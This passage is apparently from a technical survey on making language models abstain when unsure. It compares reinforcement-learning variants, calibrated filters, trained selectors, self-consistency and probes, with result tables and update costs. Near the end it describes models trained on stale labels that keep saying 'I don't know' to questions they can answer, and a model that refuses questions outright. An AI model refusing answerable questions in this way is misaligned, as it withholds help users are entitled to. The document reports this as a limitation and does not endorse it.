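Terven and colleagues fixed their confidence cut-offs in advance. At a cut-off of *t*, a right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above *t*. They tested Qwen3 14B at *t* = 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 500 from Natural Questions.

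The researchers trained four reinforcement-learning variants three times each. The variants differed in how many replies were compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. For the alternative, a selector, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,000 training questions and trained an adapter to predict which were right. They calibrated the selector's probabilities on another 500 questions.

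The baseline filter asked the original model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True". The results, averaged over both thresholds, were these:

| | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among those | Score | Natural Questions answered | Wrong among those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
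| Baseline filter, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| Baseline filter, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The two baseline filters rank the answers identically, but calibrating the probabilities on 500 marked answers turned a negative score on TriviaQA into a positive one. The selector's further gain didn't come just from having more labels, since the result stayed at +0.024 when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to rescale the baseline's scores.

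On Natural Questions, every method scored below a model that always abstains, which would get 0. At *t* = 0.85, about 34% of the answers the selector released were wrong, when fewer than 15% should have been. The calibration came from TriviaQA and didn't carry over to Natural Questions. Strict marking explains part of this, because a review of 150 responses found 40 right answers that the automatic marking had rejected. Correcting those marks left the TriviaQA advantage almost unchanged and raised the selector's score on Natural Questions to −0.004.

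Each selector run took about 0.6 hours, excluding answer preparation, compared with about 2 hours for each reinforcement-learning run, even though each selector was trained on about four times as many questions. In total, the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, plus up to 1.8 hours to prepare the answers, and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours.

### Cost and repeated mistakes

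Self-consistency with ten extra answers per question takes about eleven times as much compute as answering once. Fitting a probe on 10,000 questions requires 10,000 answers after each model update, and sampling ten extra answers per question reaches that number after 1,000 user questions. Self-consistency makes most sense for models that change often and answer few questions, or for questions where an error would have serious consequences.

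Sampling also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers that the model repeated in all 15 samples. Larger models made fewer other errors, but not fewer of these. On science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's other errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.88, but the AUC was only 0.46 for the repeated errors. This follows almost by definition, since answers that always agree get the highest possible confidence. Reasoning can make the problem worse. When Althoubi switched on Qwen3 8B's reasoning for a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%.

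A probe does better because it doesn't depend on agreement. In the Llama example, the probe's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Tan and colleagues raised the 0.79 to 0.87 by adding a second probe, which read another model's internal activity as that model processed the answer. This helps because models seldom share these mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

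### The model's own words

A filter controls what the user sees, but the model still writes "It was Churchill Downs" with full confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on two GLM models were better calibrated than the probabilities the models stated. The filter's confidence estimate can therefore differ from the confidence the model expresses, and by Evans's definition, withholding an answer doesn't make the model honest.

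A warning's accuracy may matter more to the user than its source, and the program that computes the confidence can display it beside the answer. In a study by Kapoor and colleagues, the 181 participants relied more on answers with higher confidence scores when the scores were informative, and generally ignored random scores. Displaying a score works less well for long replies, where one score may cover many claims.

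A filter also can't repair a model that has already learned to deny knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL model, the probe could only withhold more answers, because the model had produced no answers to the questions it refused.

A developer can train a model to state its measured confidence, as Hager and colleagues did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence measured from ten samples. The planned experiment failed, but a later version produced informative scores. Training also changed the model's answers, so those answers may simply have become easier to judge. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead uses a probe's confidence as the training target. For a Qwen model, the probe's average confidence was at least 0.95 on 41.6% of questions, while the model's accuracy was at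 least 95% on 57.5%. A model trained to repeat the probe's confidence could therefore learn to understate its own.

These hybrids bring back the bootstrapping problem, because a measured confidence becomes a fixed label once it is in the training data.

### What an update leaves to redo

Suppose a developer trains the model on new documents and it learns thousands of facts. The work that follows depends on the method:

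| Method | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|
| Fixed "I don't know" labels | Retest the questions, rewrite the labels and retrain the answering model |
| Rewards for fresh answers | Run more reinforcement learning, with an answer key that covers the new facts |
| Self-consistency | Check the cut-off on newly marked answers |
| Probe | Mark new answers, refit the probe and reset the cut-off |
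| Separate scorer | Check its ranking and cut-off on new answers, and retrain it if the ranking is worse |
| Hybrid | Measure confidence again and retrain the answering model |

Refitting a probe on 10,000 questions takes one answer per question, which is 1% of the million answers needed for a full label refresh in the earlier example. Checking a cut-off takes fewer answers. The marked answers should include some about newly learned facts, because an old probe or scorer may give too little confidence to answers about those facts even if it ranks familiar questions well.

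A model trained on stale labels may keep saying "I don't know" to questions it can now answer, until the developer retrains it or finds a prompt that makes it answer. An outdated filter may withhold the same answers, but the model still produces them, so the developer can release them by fixing the filter's score or lowering the cut-off.
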